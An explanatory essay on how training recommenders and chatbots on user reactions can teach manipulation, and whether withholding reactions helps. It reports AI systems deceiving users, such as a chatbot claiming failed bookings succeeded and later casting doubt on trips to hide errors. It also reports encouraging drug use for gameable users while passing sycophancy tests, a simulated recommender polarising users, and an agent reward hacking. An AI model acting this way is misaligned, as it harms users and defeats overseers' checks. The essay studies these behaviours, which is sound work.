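# Does Withholding User Reactions from an AI Model Reduce the Manipulation It Learns?

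## How user reactions reach a model, and where they can be withheld

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and a chatbot answers a person's messages. Companies often train both on user reactions, meaning any recordable response to an output, such as a click, viewing time, a rating, a reply or a return visit. Reactions cost little to collect, and they come from the people the product is for. But a user may click or come back because the system served them well, because it misled them, or because it slowly changed what they want, and the log entry is the same in each case. Training a system to get more of these reactions can therefore teach it to manipulate its users.

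An obvious remedy is to withhold some of the reactions. Developers can do this in several different ways, because they use the same reaction at different stages and for different purposes.

### A like on a feed

In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, LinkedIn engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe most of the loop between members' reactions and the model that ranks posts for most of the feed's traffic, on a network of 1.2 billion members. When a member likes a post, the system logs the like beside a record that the post appeared on the member's screen, and the log entry becomes a training label. Training adjusts the model to better predict which actions the member took, such as a like, a comment, a share, or a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time). When the member next opens the feed, the model estimates the probability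 of each action for each candidate post. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals appear first. LinkedIn repeats the training daily on new interactions.

A like also affects the member's next feed directly, not only through retraining, because the model's input includes the member's latest 1,000 logged posts, each paired with what the member did in response.

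The social network X ranks posts by the same kind of sum, and changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the weights in X's 2023 system as 13.5 for a predicted reply and 0.5 for a predicted like. In August 2026 X published weights that lowered the reply weight to 5.0. In an invented example, a quarrelsome post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a pleasant post has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like. Under the old weights the quarrelsome post ranks higher, with a score of 0.32 to about 0.22. If the reply weight is 5.0 and the like weight is unchanged, the pleasant post ranks higher, by 0.175 to 0.15. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a live system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code release back from the finished timeline and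 found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain.

In machine learning, the policy is the trained system seen as a rule that turns what it observes into an output, and the reward is the number that training is meant to raise. LinkedIn's case fits the term "reward" somewhat loosely, since the training step only makes predictions more accurate. Engagement, the amount of use a system gets, is taken into account when the weighted sum ranks the posts and again when the company compares versions. The new model brought 2.10% more time spent than its predecessor and 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that this outer loop of retraining and tuning might push a system towards long-term manipulative strategies, even where each round of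 training only predicts the next reaction.

### A heart on a chatbot's reply

Chatbot developers mostly use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains without jargon. The model writes several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. People can't rate every response by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating or reaction a response would get.

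A reward model is usually trained on the judgements of annotators, whom the developer pays to compare outputs. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model scores each response, and training adjusts the scores so that the gap between them predicts the pick. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's use of this method for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

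A user's reaction can reach a model by the same route, through a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a reward model from heart emoji. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a response and choose a heart, which they do for roughly one message in a thousand. Each response with a heart went into the training data with the label 1, along with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation; responses without a heart were labeled 0. The team trained the reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to a tenth, to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update used the one with the highest score. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety,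 were used in the same training run, each with its own prompts.

Training can use reactions other than button clicks. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's next message and scores the assistant's attempt at 100, 80, 20 or 0, or gives no score if the message is unclear. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. A chatbot also receives a user's reply immediately as input, because the next prompt includes the conversation so far. A memory feature can carry information about the user into later conversations.

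That last route is where annotators and users differ most. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. But a user who reacts is also the person in the conversation, so the model can tailor its response to whatever the conversation reveals about them.

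### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour is consistent with reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. This criterion concerns patterns of behaviour and requires no theory of machine minds. Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways the system is trying to change them. Harm, on one account they discuss, means that the person would on balance have been better off without the action.

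None of these is easy to apply. Researchers have no agreed measure of intent. Measuring harm requires a baseline, and people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed corrects a false belief. Some writers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, which is useful only because it influences them.

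Manipulation here means influencing users covertly, or in ways they would not endorse, where the influence raises the reward. This definition keeps the criteria of incentive and covertness, replaces harm with the user's own endorsement, and does not require intent. Without the intent requirement, a bad output that occurs once by accident can meet the definition, so single examples prove little and the evidence has to concern rates.

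Influence is persuasion, not manipulation, if people know that someone is trying to change their mind and assent to it. Carroll and colleagues would use the term "coercion" for influence that people notice but do not assent to, so the definition above is somewhat wider than theirs. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but people can also manipulate with true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

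Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It overlaps with manipulation, but either can occur without the other. Praise is both sycophantic and manipulative when users take it for an honest verdict and reward it with a thumbs-up. A user who asks for flattery and knows what they are getting is hardly being manipulated. A chatbot can also manipulate without flattering anyone, as when one in a simulation by Williams and colleagues learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

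### Six places to restrict a reaction

1. What the policy sees when it answers. A developer can strip the user's history, profile or latest reactions from the input. LinkedIn's 1,000 past posts would go, or a chatbot's memory.

2. Which reactions enter the reward. Meta's character team tried out several, among them hearts, thumbs and whether the user carried on chatting, and found such data noisy. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward and ended up using two of the predicted reactions only to select example responses for training. The annotators, however, ranked responses by how engaging they were, so the aim of engagement outlived the change of source. Discarding data can also backfire. Cursor at first threw out examples in which its agent issued an invalid command, and the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those never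 brought a penalty. That is reward hacking: raising the reward by a route the designers did not intend.

3. The time span over which reactions count. The horizon is the number of later steps that count when training credits an action with reward. A recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues note, so a short horizon closes off some strategies. It does not close off flattery, which pays at once. After withdrawing a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI said, in a statement that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

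4. When the reaction is collected. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat about a flight comes before the user has tried to board. Hindsight feedback is a rating that the developer collects after the rater has seen how the advice turned out. The horizon governs how credit spreads over a system's actions; the moment of collection governs what the user knows. Jackson and colleagues expect longer coding tasks to bring feedback that is rarer but "crisper", since the user will be judging a complete outcome.

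5. Whether the reward credits changes in the user. A recommender could earn credit for clicks that spring from the tastes people arrived with, and none for clicks that spring from tastes it has given them. Somebody then has to estimate how those people would have changed without the recommender, and to decide what "without" means: a feed in order of time, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all.

6. What developers see when they choose between versions. Reactions that never entered the reward can come back at this stage. Nie and colleagues judged each new version by a week-long A/B test, in which random groups of users get the old or the new model, and the measure was engagement. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off.

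### Hiding a reaction and leaving it out of the reward

It is easy to take hiding a reaction from the policy and leaving it out of the reward for the same precaution. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply the tools to keep them apart. They draw a training problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the decision, another is the utility that the system is to maximise, and the rest are facts about the world. In their example of a content recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs straight from posts to clicks. There is also a longer path:

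posts → the user's opinion → clicks

An arrow into the decision is an information link, which shows what the policy can observe when it chooses. An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something because doing so leads to more reward. The diagram allows such an incentive for the user's opinion because a path runs from the decision through the opinion to the utility.

Hiding a user's reaction from the model removes the arrow from that reaction to the model's decision. It leaves the path from the decision through the user's opinion to the reward, so the model can still increase its reward by shifting the opinion. Leaving clicks out of the reward breaks this path only if nothing else in the reward depends on the opinion. If the reward still includes viewing time, which also depends on the opinion, the path remains.

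Hiding what identifies users can still help when a harmful reply earns positive feedback from only some of them. Williams and colleagues call users gameable if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, that a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, and that a decent reply earns 0 from all. A policy that cannot tell users apart averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 from the harmful reply, so training steers it away from that reply. A policy that can recognise the gameable 2% gives the harmful reply only to them and averages +0.02. Hiding whatever identifies them removes this gain. The false report of a booking, however, can earn positive feedback from every user because none of them can see that the booking failed, so there is no identifying trait to hide.

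A chatbot that cannot detect that a user is upset cannot adapt its answer. If it can detect the user's mood but the reward doesn't depend on it, the chatbot can still adapt, though its developers lose some information about what users value.

### What a fair test would measure

For a fair test, researchers need to train versions of a model that differ only in the restriction on user reactions, give them to comparable users, and measure how often each version manipulates. They also need to measure usefulness, because a model could manipulate less simply by answering less.

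The heart experiment comes close to this design. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward and keeping the weights on annotators' helpfulness and safety the same. They assigned users at random, with at least a million prompts per version. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts, but their helpfulness scores were 4% and 16% lower. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts as a friendly chat ends and the model had learned to end chats. The result favours withholding hearts, since the version trained without them scored highest on helpfulness and said the fewest needless goodbyes. But it is weak evidence about manipulation, because users can easily see a needless goodbye and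 the team did not measure whether users were misled or ended up worse off. The helpfulness scores also apparently came from the same kind of reward model that had guided the training.

Manipulation has to be measured by something other than user reactions, or the model that manipulates users most successfully will score best. Usefulness also needs a separate measure, because a model trained without hearts will probably receive fewer of them however useful it is. The test also has to include the people at risk. Williams and colleagues found that harmful models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

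Asking users whether a system has manipulated them is unreliable because covert influence is by definition hard to notice and because the question itself can prompt people to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. But a platform has little reason to publish answers that embarrass it. Experimenters who simulate users avoid both problems because they write the users' true preferences into the program and can check directly whether a policy has shifted them. They then have to show that real people would react the same way.

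## How a recommender rewarded for clicks learns to change its users

In an invented example, a recommender shows a user one post in the morning and one in the evening, and earns a point for each click. In the morning it can show a calm post, which the user has a 30% chance of clicking, or an angry post, which the user has a 25% chance of clicking. The evening post is partisan. The user has a 40% chance of clicking it after seeing the calm post and a 50% chance after seeing the angry one, because the angry post makes the user more partisan. Over the day, the calm post brings 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 expected clicks, and the angry post brings 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. Training on the day's total therefore leads the recommender to show the angry post, which does worse in the morning but changes the user in a way that brings more clicks in the evening.

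In a causal influence diagram, the morning post reaches the reward by two routes:

morning post → morning click → reward

morning post → user's opinion → evening click → reward

The designers wanted the first route, but the second gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues define this incentive with a counterfactual in which the user sees the post that an optimal policy shows but holds the opinion that a different post would have given them. The incentive exists if this substitution changes the expected reward for every optimal policy. The incentive exists in the example because the angry post combined with the opinion that the calm post would have left brings 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 clicks instead of 0.75. In symbols, the condition is E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the reward, O_d is the opinion the user would hold after some post d, and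 U(O_d) is the reward with that opinion substituted.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that an instrumental control incentive on a variable can exist only if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The opinion the user woke up with also affects the evening click, but the morning post has no arrow to that opinion, so the recommender has no such incentive on it.

The definition excludes side effects. Suppose that the angry post had a 35% chance of a click and that only the morning click earned a reward. The policy would still show the angry post and the user would still become more partisan, but the policy would have no incentive to change the user's opinion, because the reward would be the same if the opinion had not changed. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the angry post in the original example raised the chance of an evening click only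 to 43%, the diagram would still have a path through the user's opinion, but the expected total for the day would be 0.68 clicks and the policy would show the calm post instead.

### When tampering is learnable and when a policy exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the diagram to recommenders that make a long series of choices. The input to such a system is a "state", usually a record of recent recommendations and the user's reactions to them, without which, they argue, the system could not learn. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system holds the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.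 A correct diagram therefore has to include the user's opinions, even though the system never observes them. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later opinions, since what people read can change what interests them. The result is a longer version of the path in the two-post example:

recommendation → user's later opinions → later state → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences users' opinions along this path in order to raise long-term engagement. The system doesn't need a model of those opinions to do this. Training only has to reinforce the sequences of posts that bring more clicks.

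Under their first definition, user tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect the user's opinions and doing so raises its expected reward. Learnable tampering may not occur, since training may stop early or settle on some other policy. Under their second definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

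The second definition also covers the program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, so exploiting user tampering is manipulation only when the influence is also covert or unwelcome. The definition is hard to apply outside a simulation because it compares the real policy with one trained on people whom posts cannot change.

### A simulation with five kinds of user

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulated world in which tampering could increase the recommender's reward, and trained a standard algorithm in it. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each user starts with a fixed chance of clicking on posts from each source.

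| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Posts from the opposing side polarise these users. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that is above 1 on average. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from one side seemed unrealistic.

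The recommender observes only six counts: how many posts it has shown from each source, and how many of them the user clicked. At the start of an episode all five users look the same to it.

The algorithm was tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and recommendation. Each entry estimates the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the entry towards the reward just received plus 0.999 times the highest entry for the next state. With this factor, a click 29 steps later still counts for about 97% as much as an immediate one. Commercial systems usually replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because this form of the algorithm provably converges on the best policy, whereas a network might settle on a harmless policy even where tampering would earn more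 reward.

A rough calculation shows how many clicks the recommender could gain by polarising a user. Suppose that the polarising factor is always 1.05 and that the recommender has already identified the user as strong-left. Thirty left-wing posts bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. Starting with 12 right-wing posts instead brings only 1.2 expected clicks from those posts, but raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 0.4 to about 0.72. The remaining 18 posts, all left-wing, then bring 12.9, for a total of 14.1. The first opposing post loses 0.3 of an expected click immediately and adds 0.02 for each left-wing post that follows, so it has to come early to increase the total.

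Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks revealed which kind of user was present. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, despite their low chance of a click. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it recommended posts that matched the user's initial preferences. This is good evidence that the policy was using the polarising effect, since a policy that simply varied its recommendations would have done so with the centrist too. Repeated training runs produced much the same policy, and it worked the same way on users who were not in the training population, including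 one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and 0.05 on anything else.

For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a recommender that chose at random and a simple multi-armed bandit, which picked sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with the one that had the highest click rate. The bandit got about as much reward as the learned policy. In this environment a developer could therefore have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of clicks, but Q-learning still produced the polarising policy.

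Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarising effect into the simulation themselves. They based it on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan, and they say that their version greatly simplifies it. The simulation is therefore not evidence that posts affect real people this way, or how strongly. It shows that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect if the effect exists and training credits a recommendation with later clicks. The simulated users also cannot leave. A real person who gets seven or eight disagreeable posts in a row may close the app, and the recommender would then lose all the later clicks that were supposed to make up for showing those posts.

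### User choice on YouTube

If the users of a real service end up with more extreme feeds or opinions, learned tampering is only one possible cause. The users may have looked for the material themselves. The ranking may also favour whatever gets an immediate click and change opinions as a side effect, as with the angry post with the 35% chance. Long-term steering requires that training credit recommendations for what users do later, and that this change the policy.

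Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the effect of viewers' choices from the effect of recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels, and set up four automated accounts for each person. All four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then played the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video and the third a random homepage video.

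The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the account that replayed the person's choices. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

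This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations were drawing people towards extremes they would not have chosen. It is weaker evidence against tampering, because the simulated policy also showed partisans posts that went against their leaning before it returned to their favourites. The gap between the accounts hardly changed over the 60 videos, which counts against such a strategy on YouTube, since a policy with phases would have swung back. But the study would have missed a swing that took months, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Their results also cover only desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the reach of borderline content.

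An automated account has no opinions, so the experiment measured what YouTube showed, not how that affected viewers. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes of the people whose viewing histories the experiment used, but the comparison treats those tastes as the viewers' own.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, each participant saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations that the researchers had taken from YouTube and altered. Half of the participants received a balanced set each time, with two videos on each side of the issue. For the other half, three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one they had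 just watched. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones, about the difference expected if both groups had chosen at random. Attitudes hardly changed, although the experiments could have detected shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed level, and the effect on attitudes did not differ between the two.

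Even these small shifts went in the opposite direction to the mechanism in the simulation. Participants with balanced sets saw more opposing videos, and where their attitudes differed, they were less conservative rather than more entrenched. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small susceptible group. The recommendations were also not personalised, and no algorithm was learning from the participants, so the experiments tested how easily such videos shift attitudes, but not whether a trained system would learn how to shift them.

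### Opinion change as a side effect of ranking on X

A longer experiment on a live service did find changes in opinion. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid X users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The switch did not change party allegiance or affective polarisation, which is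 the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts, which would keep appearing in a chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

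The same mechanism could explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a test cannot measure how the algorithm affected people when they first started using it. If they are right, withholding reactions from a ranking system that has been running for years would leave some of its earlier influence in place. Their own comparison has a weakness, however, because the people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not record.

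The X experiment shows that a ranking can change opinions, but not that X's training rewarded the change. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. A system that picks popular posts, including somewhat more conservative ones, could shift opinions without being rewarded for the shift, and this simpler explanation fits everything Gauthier and colleagues measured. Still, following an account lastingly changes a user's feed and can lead to later clicks, so training on later clicks would reward a system for getting users to follow accounts.

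*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the ranking of social media feeds affects hostility between parties. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either the usual ranking of their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another inserted news from credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the long-term trend in the United States has been a rise of about 0.6 points a year. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect. The result gives a sense of scale, but it is not an estimate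 of the harm done by ranking for engagement, because some alternatives also added or replaced posts, and better material can make a feed less divisive even if the old ranking did little damage.

Recommenders also adapt to changes in user behaviour that they did not cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign, which was part of a content moderation effort meant to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and its feeds stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. A temporary change in users therefore had a lasting effect on what they saw, which is one part of tampering. The other part is a recommendation policy that has learned to cause the change in users, whereas here the platform's campaign caused it.

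### Recommenders trained on later engagement

Many deployed systems give a recommendation no credit for clicks it leads to later. LinkedIn trains its feed model to predict a member's next actions, and *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes auction-based recommenders as optimising "myopically for short-term engagement metrics". Such systems can change users' opinions as a side effect, but the training step does not favour a post for doing so.

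Companies have been trying to make recommenders account for longer-term effects. The auction paper adds reinforcement learning so that the ranking accounts for how recommendations affect what users do later. *AURO* (2023) describes a system trained to bring users back. It ran on a live platform for two weeks, with the seven-day return rate as the main measure. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), a recommender chose items for a homepage banner by predicting how much users would listen over the next 60 days. It produced fewer first listens than a control version that aimed for them, but median listening over the 60 days was more than 80% higher.

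Kasirzadeh and Evans believe that nearly all leading recommenders of this kind can learn to tamper with their users, and the audio result shows that the gains from optimizing over a longer period can be large. It is less clear how common such systems are. According to *RecoMind* (2025), moving from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning is still costly and risky for an industrial service. Its own gains came within a single session, which leaves little time for a change in someone's opinions to increase the system's reward.

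These live tests also don't show whether any steering took place, since an 80% gain in listening could come from better-chosen shows or from a habit that people would rather not have. The variants in the audio experiment estimated how "sticky" each item was, meaning how much listening it tends to bring once someone has started it. This suggests better selection of items more than a strategy for changing the listener, but the experimenters measured only how much people listened, not their tastes.

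No audit or field experiment described here was designed to detect whether a deployed recommender had learned to steer its users over the long term, and none found one that had. The audio experiment compared recommenders designed to increase later listening with one that was not, so it would have been close to a fair test if it had also surveyed listeners before and after about what they themselves wanted.

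## What chatbots learn when user feedback is the reward

A recommender can only show people what others have made, so it usually needs many posts to change someone's tastes. A chatbot writes its own replies, so it can flatter or mislead a user in one message, and the thumbs-up may come seconds later. Training can therefore reward manipulation even if it gives a reply no credit for anything that happens after the rating.

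### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users in four settings, which they divided into 28 variants.

| Setting | Variants | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12 | Describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and likes encouragement to give in | To encourage it |
| Booking | 4 | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, which fails out of the user's sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
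| Advice | 8 | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and has a good time if they do | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 4 | Asks a loaded question from one of four political positions | To agree, however extreme the view |

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so that the chatbot was never given the same one twice. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Another copy of Llama played the users, except in the advice setting, where Williams and colleagues found it too unrealistic and mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

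In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the user model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The program marked the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues then trained the chatbot on these marks and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

Replies were marked relative to one another, which helps explain how a well-behaved model could end up giving dangerous advice. Nearly all of Llama's first replies to a gambler might be sensible, but some will be slightly more approving of the gambling than others, and those get the thumbs-up. After the update, that tone is normal, and the next thumbs-up goes to replies that are even more approving.

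Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for approval to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as borrowing against future winnings, and gave advice on hiding it. In the booking setting, users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. The trained chatbot told users that the booking had gone through, kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful after the same training, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of Llama.

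Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble, so their results show what such training can produce but give little evidence of how often it does so in real products. They call the advice setting unrealistic because its users enjoy the harmful step and then rate the chatbot more highly. The booking setting is easier to defend. Its bookings always failed, whereas most real ones succeed, but a chatbot that sees the error message can learn to lie only when a booking fails. Rarer failures would give training fewer examples of the lie but wouldn't reduce the reward for each one.

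### Targeting 2% of users

Not all people who seek help with an addiction are likely to reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users and users who rated such encouragement poorly. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and give everyone else sound advice. Lowering the share of gameable users to 2% hardly weakened the effect, and an arbitrary cue, such as a favourite colour, could replace the description.

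In one pair of conversations, a model trained with 10% gameable users gave opposite advice in response to the same message. A restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked whether to take some to get through the working week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as treating the chatbot's words as absolute truth, but urged him to find other ways of staying alert when the profile described him as willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family.

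Standard tests did not detect the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. In one sycophancy test, quiz questions include the user's guess, to see whether it changes the model's accuracy. In the other, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths that the user claims to like, to dislike or to have written. In the toxicity test, the model completes a partial sentence. None of the tests includes a person who seems to depend on a chatbot's advice, which is the cue that brings out the harmful replies.

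A developer who already suspected the therapy conversations could have caught the problem by asking another language model to judge the replies. This check worked in the therapy and politics settings, where the harm was blatant, but often failed in the booking and advice settings, where the trained chatbot steered people more subtly.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also of limited help. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and its reasoning often included explicit plans to mislead them. In an extreme case, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die in agony from taking methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, sometimes arguing that the doctors were wrong. The chatbot had answered without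 written reasoning during training, so such reasoning had never been rewarded. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They are cautious about treating it as evidence of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

### Safety data and a filter

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the harm while still training on user feedback. They mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, in which people had compared safer and less safe answers, making up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem had shrunk. The safety examples probably had this effect because they resemble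 the tests more than they resemble a therapy chat with a dependent user. A model that can tell these situations apart can do well on the tests while still giving harmful replies in therapy chats.

The other remedy is a form of withholding. GPT-4o-mini screened each conversation before the update and vetoed those it classified as harmful, so the user's thumbs-up on them did not count. Williams and colleagues tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer one with written principles, and a five-point scale on which any score above 2 led to a veto. A fourth version used the vetoed replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, and no version was clearly the best.

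In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false reports of success. The chatbot learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, so that the user would give up the booking and never hear about the error. The judge did not filter this out, even though it had been told that users could not see the error and that hiding it counted as deception. The new behaviour is arguably worse, because a traveller finds out about a false booking at the airport at the latest, while someone talked out of a trip may never find out why.

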